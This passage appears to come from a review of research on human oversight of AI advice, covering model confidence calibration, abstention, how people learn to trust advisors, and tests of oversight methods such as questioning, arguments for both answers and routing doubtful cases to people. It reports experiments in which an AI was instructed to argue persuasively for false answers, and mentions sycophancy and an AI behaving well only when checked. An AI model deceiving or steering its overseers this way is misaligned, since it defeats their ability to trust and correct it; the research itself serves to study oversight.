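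The same paper cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than others to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, while wrong advice misled novices more easily. People who are confident in their own judgment are thus less likely to follow advice, whether it is good or bad.

This protection helps less as the advisor becomes more accurate. Suppose an overseer answers 100 yes-or-no questions. They are sure about 40 and get 36 of those right, and they guess the other 60 and get 30 right. If the AI is right 80% of the time on both kinds, an overseer who keeps their own answer when sure and copies the AI otherwise gets 84 right, more than either would alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same policy gets 93 right, slightly fewer than copying the AI throughout. Relying on their own certainty helps only if the overseer is more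 accurate than the AI on the questions they feel sure about.

An overseer who is unsure of nearly everything can't use their own confidence to choose which outputs to question, so they will tend to accept every answer or rely on how sure the AI sounds. Their confidence can also mislead them. As tasks get harder, people's confidence usually falls by less than their accuracy, so they are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Overseers may therefore defer too much on a routine task that they find unfamiliar, and overrule the AI on a hard one where they wrongly think they see a mistake.

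### How well language models' confidence tracks their accuracy

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the hard-easy effect in AI models too. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, and mostly underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

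To vary difficulty without changing the subject, the researchers also had the models guess the age at which a person would die and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables supplied the true chance. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Over all the ranges, the five models marketed as reasoning models did much better, with an average confidence of 53.5% and a true chance of 54.2%. The six chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and a true chance of 52.8%.

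Michael and colleagues mention an explanation that applies to both people and models. If confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as tasks get harder. An AI's confidence is therefore most inflated on the hardest tasks, where a warning would help an overseer most.

A more accurate model's stated confidence isn't necessarily a better guide to whether its answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its actual chance of being right.

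A model can also be badly overconfident while its forecasts still help predict which of its attempts will succeed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed eight that already had solutions and five with faulty or unclear statements. The model's average forecast for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%. But it solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance, and only five of the other 70. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

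This was an unusually severe test of calibration because the model chose problems it had forecast a high chance of solving, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. It also forecast whether it would find a proof, not how likely a finished answer was to be right. The 71% is imprecise because there were only nine successes. Still, an overseer would have been wrong to take the forecasts literally or to ignore them.

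*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right when they do. This goes too far, since the results above show that stated confidence rises with accuracy in many tests, though not in all, as Xu and colleagues found with their deception transcripts.

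*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. How widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than this stated confidence does. An overseer might therefore learn more from a number that a developer computes from these probabilities than from the model's stated confidence.

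### How readers respond to fluent and hedged answers

Most AI answers don't include a confidence percentage, so readers have to infer confidence from the writing. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people mistake polished style for reliability. A longer answer has room for more citations and assertive phrases, and may persuade people more without being more accurate. Sah and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Van Swol and Sniezek in which judges met their advisors face to face, and so had other cues, but the advisors' written statements of confidence still influenced them most.

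*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people over-rely on confident models in more than one language. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", reduced over-reliance among people looking up information. But such hedging helps an overseer only if the model hedges more when it is wrong.

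Models don't hedge much. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models tended to sound helpful and decisive rather than express uncertainty. In one 2023 study, they stated an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality. Other researchers found that models explained probabilities less often when a scenario was severe or the user seemed anxious. Users may therefore get less information about uncertainty in situations where a mistake would be especially harmful.

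### When the AI declines to answer

An AI can also signal doubt by giving no advice, which researchers call abstention. Earlier studies found that people dislike it when a model refuses a request for safety reasons. Wolczynski and colleagues wanted to know how occasional abstention affects the advice that an AI does give.

The analysis covered the 455 of 600 recruits who passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each person made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement planning. Every decision had two equally good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, stated their confidence, read the AI's message and chose again. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

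One group read that the AI would advise only when its advice seemed helpful. On two of decisions three to six, chosen at random, they saw the message "No advice available." The other group read that the AI would always advise, and on two of those decisions it recommended a good option they had not chosen, even if their own choice was already good. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended to each person in both groups a good option other than their first choice, and the researchers counted how often people switched.

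| Participants | Switched when the AI always advised | Switched when the AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own skill in the top 30% (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of abstention differed significantly between self-rated experts and less confident people, although the fall among the less confident was not significant on its own. Among the experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in accepting advice. On questions they had first answered badly, experts in both groups accepted advice about equally often before the first abstention, or the equivalent point with the AI that always advised (61% and 57%). Afterwards, they accepted it 67% of the time with the AI that sometimes abstained and 41% of the time with the one that always advised.

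Wolczynski and colleagues think that experts tire of comparing each recommendation with their own opinion. Experts whose AI sometimes abstained did report less mental effort (2.1 instead of 2.6 on a five-point scale), while non-experts reported no change. But in the statistical model, lower effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of extra acceptance, compared with the 15-point difference in the table. Experts weren't more confident in the AI's recommendations when it sometimes abstained, so they don't seem to have concluded that its remaining advice was better.

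The advisor abstained at random and its advice was always sound, so people had no good reason to infer anything about the quality of its advice from its silences. This design isolates people's reaction to silence, but it also made every extra acceptance harmless or beneficial, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people tell right advice from wrong. If experts accept more advice because they are less tired of it, they might accept more wrong advice too.

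Abstention that follows the model's accuracy would also help. If Advisor B withheld its 50 unsure answers, its remaining advice would be right 90% of the time, and the judge would be correct to accept all of it. But five wrong answers would still reach the judge, with nothing to distinguish them from the other 45.

### What a confidence signal would need

An AI's confidence helps an overseer only if it varies from one answer to the next and is higher when the AI is right. The overseer also needs to know how often the AI has been right at each level of confidence on similar tasks, because the stated percentage may be far too high. A stated number is better than a confident tone because people can compare it with the results and hold the AI accountable for it. Developers would also have to avoid rewarding models for confidence that merely impresses raters.

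Even an honest signal may not justify overruling a much better AI. Suppose an AI answers 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, the overseer alone would be right 60% of the time, and the AI flags the 50 answers it is least sure about. If half of the flagged answers are wrong, an overseer who replaces all 50 with their own will get about 30 right instead of 25. Flagging that accurately requires a d′ of about 1.9. The forecasts for the mathematical conjectures correspond to a d′ of about 0.8, at which about nine of the 50 flagged answers would be wrong. An overseer who replaced all 50 would then get about 30 right instead of 41.

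The overseer could still use the weaker signal to choose which answers to check more closely, for example by running the program or looking up a citation. The 50 flagged answers would contain about nine errors, compared with two or three in 50 answers picked at random.

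## Learning from feedback how far to trust an advisor

Checking an AI's answers catches mistakes and also shows how good the AI is. An overseer who has seen 50 of a model's programs run correctly has some reason to trust the next one, however confident or hesitant the model sounds. How much people learn this way depends on whether they find out if the advice was right and on what they already believed about the advisor.

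### How advisors gain and lose a reputation

Yaniv and Kleinberger found that judges form an opinion of an advisor quickly and revise it asymmetrically. A good reputation may therefore be easier to lose than to gain.

That asymmetry is reasonable when errors are rare. Suppose an overseer is unsure whether a model is right 99% or 90% of the time. A right answer is 1.1 times as likely if the model's accuracy is 99%, while an error is ten times as likely if it is 90%, so one error cancels about 24 right answers. If 50 programs run properly and the next one crashes, the evidence still favours 99% by about 12 to 1. The asymmetry is much weaker for poorer advisors. If the overseer is unsure whether an advisor is right 75% or 50% of the time, an error cancels fewer than two right answers.

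People can also be slow to give up a good opinion of an advisor. In *Unrealistic Optimism in Advice Taking* (Leong and Zaki, 2017), 26 people watched three fictional financial advisors predict whether a stock would rise or fall. The advisors were right 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. Participants bet on whether each prediction would be right before it was made, and then saw the outcome. Over 36 predictions from each advisor, they bet on the best advisor 84% of the time and on the worst 23% of the time. They bet on the middle advisor 67% of the time, although his predictions were no better than chance.

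Those bets cost nothing on average, since betting for or against a coin toss pays the same. Participants then predicted a new stock themselves, with the advisors' recommendations available. They followed the middle advisor 68% of the time, which cost them money because the stock's recent trend was a better predictor.

Leong and Zaki explain the result by optimistic starting beliefs and confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence that contradicts what one expects. In their model, a person who expects an advisor to be right treats an error partly as if it had been a success:

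weight of an error = b × (chance of a right answer) + (1 − b) × (chance of an error)

The term b is the distance between the person's current estimate of the advisor's accuracy and 50%. If the estimate is 70%, b is 0.2. An error is normally five times as likely from an advisor who is right 50% of the time as from one who is right 90% of the time (0.50 versus 0.10). With the discount, these values become 0.50 and 0.26, so the error counts as less than twice as likely. This model fitted 19 of the 26 participants better than one without confirmation bias. Under the model, they began by believing, on average, that an advisor they knew nothing about was 62% accurate. Without the bias, experience would have corrected that optimism.

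In a second experiment, 30 people saw star ratings that supposedly summarised each advisor's past performance. Two advisors were each right half the time, but participants bet on the one with three stars 76% of the time and the one with two stars 42% of the time. A third experiment used ratings from real participants. One group rated the advisors after the task, and a second group saw the average ratings before starting. The first group bet on the coin-toss advisor 58% of the time and the second group 65% of the time. The first group had given that advisor an average of 2.97 out of five, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the second group may have read a middling rating as a sign of skill.

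In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Leong recommends publishing figures on advisors' performance so that people needn't rely on general impressions. People who use AI models already have many such figures from test scores. These could give an overseer a more accurate starting belief about a model, but only if the tests resemble the overseer's own tasks.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

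Judges who never learn the right answers can still notice how often an advisor shares their opinion. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) tested whether people learn about advisors this way. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, stated their confidence, heard a virtual advisor's opinion and answered again. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants were correct about 70% of the time. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half received no feedback on individual answers.

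In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisors were right either 80% or 60% of the time, and their errors were independent of the participants' errors. The more accurate advisors had more influence in both groups, so people could learn something without feedback. Agreement works as a cue in this case because people who are usually right usually agree with each other.

The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. One advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, and another was right 60% of the time and agreed 80% of the time. Without feedback, participants rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent. Accuracy made no detectable difference to these ratings, though it had a small effect on how far the advice moved participants. Even participants with feedback were somewhat more influenced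 by advisors who agreed with them more often than by equally accurate ones who agreed less.

In the third experiment, three advisors had the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement, but differed in when they agreed with participants. The 23 participants without feedback tended to trust the advisor who agreed with them when they were already sure. The 25 with feedback trusted that advisor least, perhaps because they learned little from it that they didn't already know. People without feedback therefore seem to count agreement more heavily when they are confident.

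This method fails when the advisor knows much more than the judge. Suppose the judge is right on a share a of yes-or-no questions, the advisor on a share b, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The table shows how often they agree.

| Advisor's real accuracy | Agreement with a judge who is right 60% of the time | 80% | 95% |
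|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| 80% | 56.0% | 68.0% | 77.0% |
| 95% | 59.0% | 77.0% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 59.8% | 79.4% | 94.1% |

Pescetelli and Yeung point out that a judge who treats the rate of agreement as the advisor's accuracy will always underrate a good advisor. A judge who is right 60% of the time would agree with even a perfect advisor on only 60% of questions. Judges who know their own accuracy could correct for this by solving the formula for b. But the 60% accurate judge's rates of agreement with a 95% accurate advisor and a 99% accurate advisor would differ by less than one percentage point. The judge would need about 15,000 questions before that difference was twice the standard error.

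A person who judges an AI by how often it agrees with them also counts its most useful answers against it. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 95% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time, the AI was right in 380 of their 410 disagreements, but the person would treat all 410 as signs of a bad advisor. Giving more weight to questions the person feels sure about helps only if they know enough to be sure of some answers. In Pescetelli and Yeung's simulations of groups, members who were bad at the task could hardly tell good advisors from poor ones.

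If the AI is sycophantic or shares the overseer's mistakes, its agreement with the overseer makes it look better than it is. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports that agreement can also worsen people's overconfidence.

### AI advisors with good and bad records

The advisors in these experiments gave forecasts or short opinions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied AI advisors that argue for their answers in conversation. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated their confidence in each answer. Students got only about half of the questions right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

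In each experiment, the researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and let it make false statements. Over the first four conversations, the AI built a track record of being right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's initial answer.

1. **Feedback.** In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they had been very unsure about, and the AI's claim was true for about half of them.
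2. **No feedback.** In the second, 128 students followed the same procedure but never saw the correct answers.
3. **Both, at random.** In the third, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Some had conversations, and others saw only a one-line hint from the AI. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so the AI always argued for a false answer.
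4. **Human advisors.** In the fourth, 263 American adults received advice from GPT-5 or from another participant, with feedback. They had been confident about the fifth question, and the advisor's claim was true about half the time.

GPT-4.5 was the advisor in the first three experiments. The next table shows how many participants adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment and advisor | Feedback | Advisor right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
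|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Feedback made a large difference in the third experiment. Students who learned the correct answers followed the AI with a perfect record 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Students without feedback followed them 38% and 48% of the time, respectively, which was not a statistically significant difference. The pattern was similar for the hints, so people may have just learned whether the AI's answers were worth following, without forming a special bond through conversation.

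Feedback still didn't protect people from a persuasive AI. In the first experiment, students followed an advisor on 61% of final questions even though it had just been wrong four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure the students were. Students rated this advisor's reliability at only 2.5 on a seven-point scale, so many followed advice from a source they rated as unreliable.

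Seeing that an AI had been right also made students more likely to accept its later false claims. In the first experiment, students accepted 96% of the false claims from the AI that had been right four times, although this figure comes from only 24 people. In the third experiment, students who had seen feedback gave up a correct answer for a false one 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had the same advisor but no feedback.

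Students without feedback could learn little from agreement in these experiments, because the AI agreed with each student in two of the first four conversations and disagreed in the other two, regardless of its track record. Jones and colleagues suggest this is one reason their results differ from Pescetelli and Yeung's. They also cite Yaniv and Kleinberger, whose judges could learn about advisors without feedback when dating historical events. An advisor who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously ignorant, but a wrong choice between two answers is less revealing, and a fluent explanation can make it seem plausible.

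Participants generally trusted the AI from the start. In the fourth experiment, they adopted its answer in 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them. Their trust could therefore rise little when the AI had a perfect record, but it fell when the record was mixed. This fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that reputations are easier to lose than to gain. People who receive no feedback may keep trusting the AI as much as they did at the start.

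### AI and human advisors

Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, participants' final answers matched the AI's 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65%. The researchers called both "an advisor", but 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as an AI. The comparison doesn't show that people prefer machines as such, because the human advisors were other participants with no special knowledge, the researchers assigned their positions at random, and the AI's messages were about four times as long.

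A perfect record helped the AI much more than it helped human advisors. Participants followed the AI 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, compared with 51% and 45% for human advisors. The human advisors may have undermined their record with bad explanations, since people may sensibly attribute a right answer to luck when the reason given for it is wrong. Even when arguing for a true answer, human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The AI did so in about 5%.

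The experiments have other limits. Participants earned nothing for correct answers, and each had only five short conversations in one session. The researchers also chose the final questions so that the AI always disagreed, which made large changes of mind possible. A programmer who uses a model for months might learn more, or might stop paying attention.

### When true claims are more persuasive

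If true claims were much easier to defend than false ones, people could rely on argument where they have no feedback. But in the first experiment, students accepted 76% of the AI's true claims and 82% of its false ones on the final question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the fourth experiment, participants accepted 78% of the AI's true claims and 63% of its false ones, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Human advisors did better when defending true claims, succeeding with 65% of them and 33% of false ones.

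Jones and colleagues then pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its track record couldn't explain the result. Participants adopted 81% of the AI's true claims and 71% of its false ones. Their d′ was about 0.3, somewhat worse than the 0.43 in the ten data sets in *Beyond AI advice*. However, they tended to accept advice, unlike the participants in those data sets, who tended to reject it.

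True claims had an advantage over false ones mainly when participants had been sure of their first answer. The advantage was about one percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and about 17 points for people who had been 90% confident. Nearly all of this difference came from people who were confident and right, because they resisted false claims better. But only 21% of first answers had a confidence of 90% or more, and 45% of those were wrong, so the advantage protected only about 12% of answers. Overseers of a more capable AI may rarely have this protection, since they often lack a confident opinion of their own.

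Conversation also seems to have been necessary. In the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 81% of true claims and 48% of false ones in the first four conversations. With bare hints, they accepted 25% of true claims and 32% of false ones. Yet the students who had resisted false claims in conversation did not become warier of the AI on the final question. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

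People who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, but those who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder. The AI was more persuasive when its opening message flattered the participant, although the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference.

### Mistakes and deliberate misleading

Even participants who noticed that the AI was often wrong couldn't tell why. After the first experiment, students rated how likely it was that the advisor had made honest errors or that someone had instructed it to mislead them. For the AI that was always wrong at first, the average ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.7 for honest errors and 5.9 for instructed deception, and for the AI with a mixed record, both were 4.9. The correct explanation was the instruction to mislead, since the model could answer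 the questions correctly when asked normally.

The students had little evidence to go on. Feedback showed them that an answer was wrong, but not why the advisor gave it. An honest advisor who guessed on four two-option questions would get all four wrong about 6% of the time, and one who shared a common misconception would do so more often.

How an overseer should respond to a model's errors depends on their cause. If the model is just bad at date calculations, the overseer can check its dates and keep using it for other work. But if it has been steering the overseer towards a particular outcome, even its correct answers may serve that aim, and the overseer should distrust everything it has done. Jones and colleagues worry that people will mistake signs of a hidden aim for ordinary errors and respond too mildly.

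### What a track record can prove

Even a perfect record says less than people might expect. Suppose an overseer checks n answers, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If the AI's true error rate is e, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

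| Answers checked, all correct | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Four correct answers, the best record in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, are thus compatible with an advisor that is wrong half the time. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more takes about 300 checks with no errors, which is almost four weeks of full-time work if each check takes half an hour. An overseer who finds one error needs about 470 checks to reach the same bound. A crash after 50 good programs raises the upper bound on the error rate from 5.8% to about 9%.

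The upper bound is cautious, and the likely error rate is lower. Someone who initially considers every error rate equally likely should expect an error rate of about 17% after an advisor gives four correct answers. The students in the first experiment were right only about half the time on their own, so it was sensible to follow an advisor with that record. They accepted false claims because the advisor's behaviour had changed. But while four correct answers can justify preferring an AI's answer to a guess, they are far too few to justify approving its work unchecked when one error in a hundred would do serious harm.

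The calculation is also valid only if the checked answers resemble the unchecked ones. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on routine tasks but fails on 20% of unusual ones, which make up a tenth of its work. Its overall error rate is 2%. An overseer who checks 300 routine tasks will find no errors and conclude that the rate is below 1%. Checking more routine tasks would only make the overseer more confident in this wrong estimate. A random sample of 300 tasks from all the model's work would include about 30 unusual tasks and about six errors.

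Overseers can sample at random only if they can check whatever the sample contains. People tend to check what is easy to check, and the model may be least reliable on the rest. If an AI behaved well only while someone was checking, overseers could not use the checks to calculate how far to trust it.

Checkers can also miss errors. If a checker notices only half of the mistakes in the answers they examine, 300 apparently clean answers give an upper bound of 2% on the error rate. The experts in the *EduPanel* study flagged 44% of planted errors, which would put the bound at about 2.3%. When a developer replaces a model with a new version, the old track record is useful only as far as the new version behaves like the old one.

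### Oversight tasks by type of feedback

Jones and colleagues note that the immediate, unambiguous feedback in their experiments may be rare in everyday use. Feedback can come late, partly reflect causes other than the advice, or never come. The table applies these distinctions to oversight.

| Feedback | Examples | What the overseer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Code with automatic tests, machine-checked proofs | The AI's error rate on whatever the test or checker covers |
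| Delayed | Financial or dietary advice, security holes in software | The error rate of past work, after more work has already relied on the AI |
| Confounded | Job applications, business decisions | Little from any one case, because other causes affect the outcome |
| Never available | Disputed historical or political questions, many personal decisions | Nothing directly; people fall back on agreement, confidence and style |

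Immediate feedback makes it practical to collect hundreds of checks, but it covers only part of what the overseer wants to know. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement means what they intended.

When feedback is delayed, mistakes accumulate before anyone notices them. If a team accepts 20 programs each working day and takes a month to discover security holes, it accepts about 400 programs before learning whether the first ones were safe. By then, a new model may also have replaced the old one. The delay matters less if the team can easily undo its decisions.

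Learning from confounded feedback takes many more cases. Suppose that job applications written with good advice succeed 30% of the time and those written with bad advice 20% of the time. An applicant would need about 200 applications to tell good advice from bad with no more than a 5% chance of error either way. Few people apply for that many jobs, but an organisation could pool results from many users or randomly assign users to different advisors.

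A longer record doesn't help people judge an advisor if they never learn whether its advice was right. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students followed an AI that had always been wrong as readily as one that had always been right. Raters may get better at a task with practice, but without correct answers they can also become more consistent in the same mistakes.

Many real tasks mix these types. A lawyer can look up the citations in an AI's draft within minutes. The court's ruling takes months and depends on the facts and the judge as well as the draft. Nobody will ever know whether a different argument would have done better. If every citation turns out to be real, the lawyer has good evidence about the AI's citations and hardly any about its choice of argument.

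## Oversight methods tested on people

Overseers who seldom learn whether an AI was right need help judging each answer when they receive it. Researchers have tested letting people question the AI, research its answer online, check only the answers it is unsure about, or read two AIs arguing opposite sides. These methods can help people accept more of the AI's right answers, reject more of its wrong ones, or both. To be worth using for accuracy alone, a method should also produce more accurate decisions than simple deference, which means copying the AI every time.

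Few methods have passed that last test. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (cited in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*). When the AI was better than people, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone.

### Questioning the AI

Bowman and colleagues (2022) seemed to have found an exception. Their participants answered hard multiple-choice questions while talking to a language model, and did better than either people or the model did alone. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension with long stories. Participants said it helped to cross-examine the model and ask it for specific facts.

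Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for part of the gain. They suggest that people often answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. On the MMLU questions, people who ended with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and people who ended with a wrong one had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had produced the gain, longer conversations should have led to more right answers.

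This strategy can outperform both the person and the model even if no one spots a mistake in the model's reasoning. But like the earlier strategy of copying the AI only when unsure, it stops helping as the model improves, because the person's knowledge is useful only where the model lacks it.

The reanalysis is indirect because it uses conversation length to estimate what people knew. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. The explanation also doesn't account for the results on QuALITY, where conversation length made no difference. Participants there had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, so they could hardly have known the answers beforehand.

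Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help less. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and taught them the tactics that Bowman's participants had recommended. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand.

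Participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking to the model, significantly less than the model's own 75%. They fell short because they were not good enough at telling which of its answers to trust. They corrected 72 of the model's 192 errors but gave a wrong answer in about 103 of the 576 cases where it was right. Their final answers therefore matched the model's about 82% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a d′ of 0.6. They did not trust the model too little overall, since the typical probability they gave its answer rose from 53% to 81%, slightly more than its accuracy justified.

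Overseers contributed little even to some of the 72 corrections. In 20 of them, the model had given the wrong answer beforehand but supported the right one during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it said, or both. Catching contradictions wouldn't work against a model that is consistently wrong or lies competently.

### Arguments for both answers

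Before questioning the model, half of the participants also read its argument for each answer. They ended with 73% correct, compared with 69% for the others. The 69% was significantly below the model's 75% and the 73% was not, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

The arguments mainly made people more cautious about agreeing with the model, which in signal detection terms is a stricter threshold. Someone who started out 50% confident in the model's answer would typically have ended up 74% confident after reading both arguments, and 83% confident without them. Participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Their planned test of whether the arguments made people better at distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones found no significant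 effect.

Readers of both arguments also stated probabilities that were further from the truth on average, because the model was usually right and they trusted it less.

### Researching the AI's answer online

People can't learn much from questioning a model if the model is their only source. Recchia and colleagues therefore let people search the web in their second experiment, which is as close as most overseers come to ground-truth feedback before they decide. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, did about 20 minutes of research, and gave a third. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

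About half of the freelancers also received six research questions from GPT-4 that might help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, one suggestion was to look up the exact meaning of a disputed word. The group with this guidance was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, and neither did better than copying GPT-4. People with the guidance moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as people without it, but less far towards its right ones.

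The quality of the suggestions may explain the failure. A model can't easily direct someone to a mistake it hasn't detected itself. Experts looked at the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

More worryingly, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after searching, even when the answer was wrong. A common explanation from participants, reported in the conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), was that they had found nothing to contradict the AI, so it was probably right.

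The strength of that reasoning depends on how good the search was. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and a search would expose 80% of its wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise a person's confidence from 75% to 94%. If the search would expose only 20% of the wrong answers, finding nothing should raise confidence to 79%. A non-expert who spends 20 minutes on evidence law is probably closer to the second case.

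Even the weaker search should lower people's average confidence in wrong answers, from 75% to 63% in this example, because it would sometimes expose one, but the freelancers' average confidence rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, since people seem to have counted support for any part of the AI's answer as support for its conclusion. Web pages could also have contributed if they contained the same mistakes as GPT-4.

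The last 39 freelancers earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose after research. Sah and colleagues found that people with no feedback rely on how confident the advisor sounds. The freelancers could look for feedback, but many lacked the expertise to recognise it.

Ten other freelancers researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They were also right 73% of the time, but their scores varied much more. Two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two got 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have helped weaker freelancers and held back stronger ones, but the evidence is weak because the group was tiny and people weren't randomly assigned to it.

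Hiding the AI's answer might therefore help good researchers, but it wouldn't always be enough because, as Recchia and colleagues point out, overseers may guess what a model would say. Someone deciding whether a generally reliable model is telling the truth about its own aims may start out believing it.

### Sending people the doubtful cases

The experiments so far asked people to check every answer, including the many that the AI got right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to decide only where the AI's confidence was low. The task was to judge whether a sentence written by Gemini, Google's language model, was accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels.

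The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict, rather than using a confidence rating generated by the model. This measure tracked accuracy fairly well.

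The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual members of the public, who could search the web, were right on 75.1%, and the majority verdict of several people per sentence was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers therefore used people's verdicts on these 280 sentences and kept the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638.

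| Who decides the 280 doubtful sentences | Right, of 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 169 | 87.7% |
| The majority of people without AI help | 200 | 89.3% |
| The majority of people who see the AI's evidence | 237 | 91.3% |

Both combinations did significantly better than the AI alone, so this method beats simply deferring to the AI. People without AI help didn't have to judge advice, just as they don't with independent judgment and a human tie-breaker. The gain came from choosing where to use them. Xu and colleagues gained almost nothing from a similar approach, but their model was rarely wrong where people were right.

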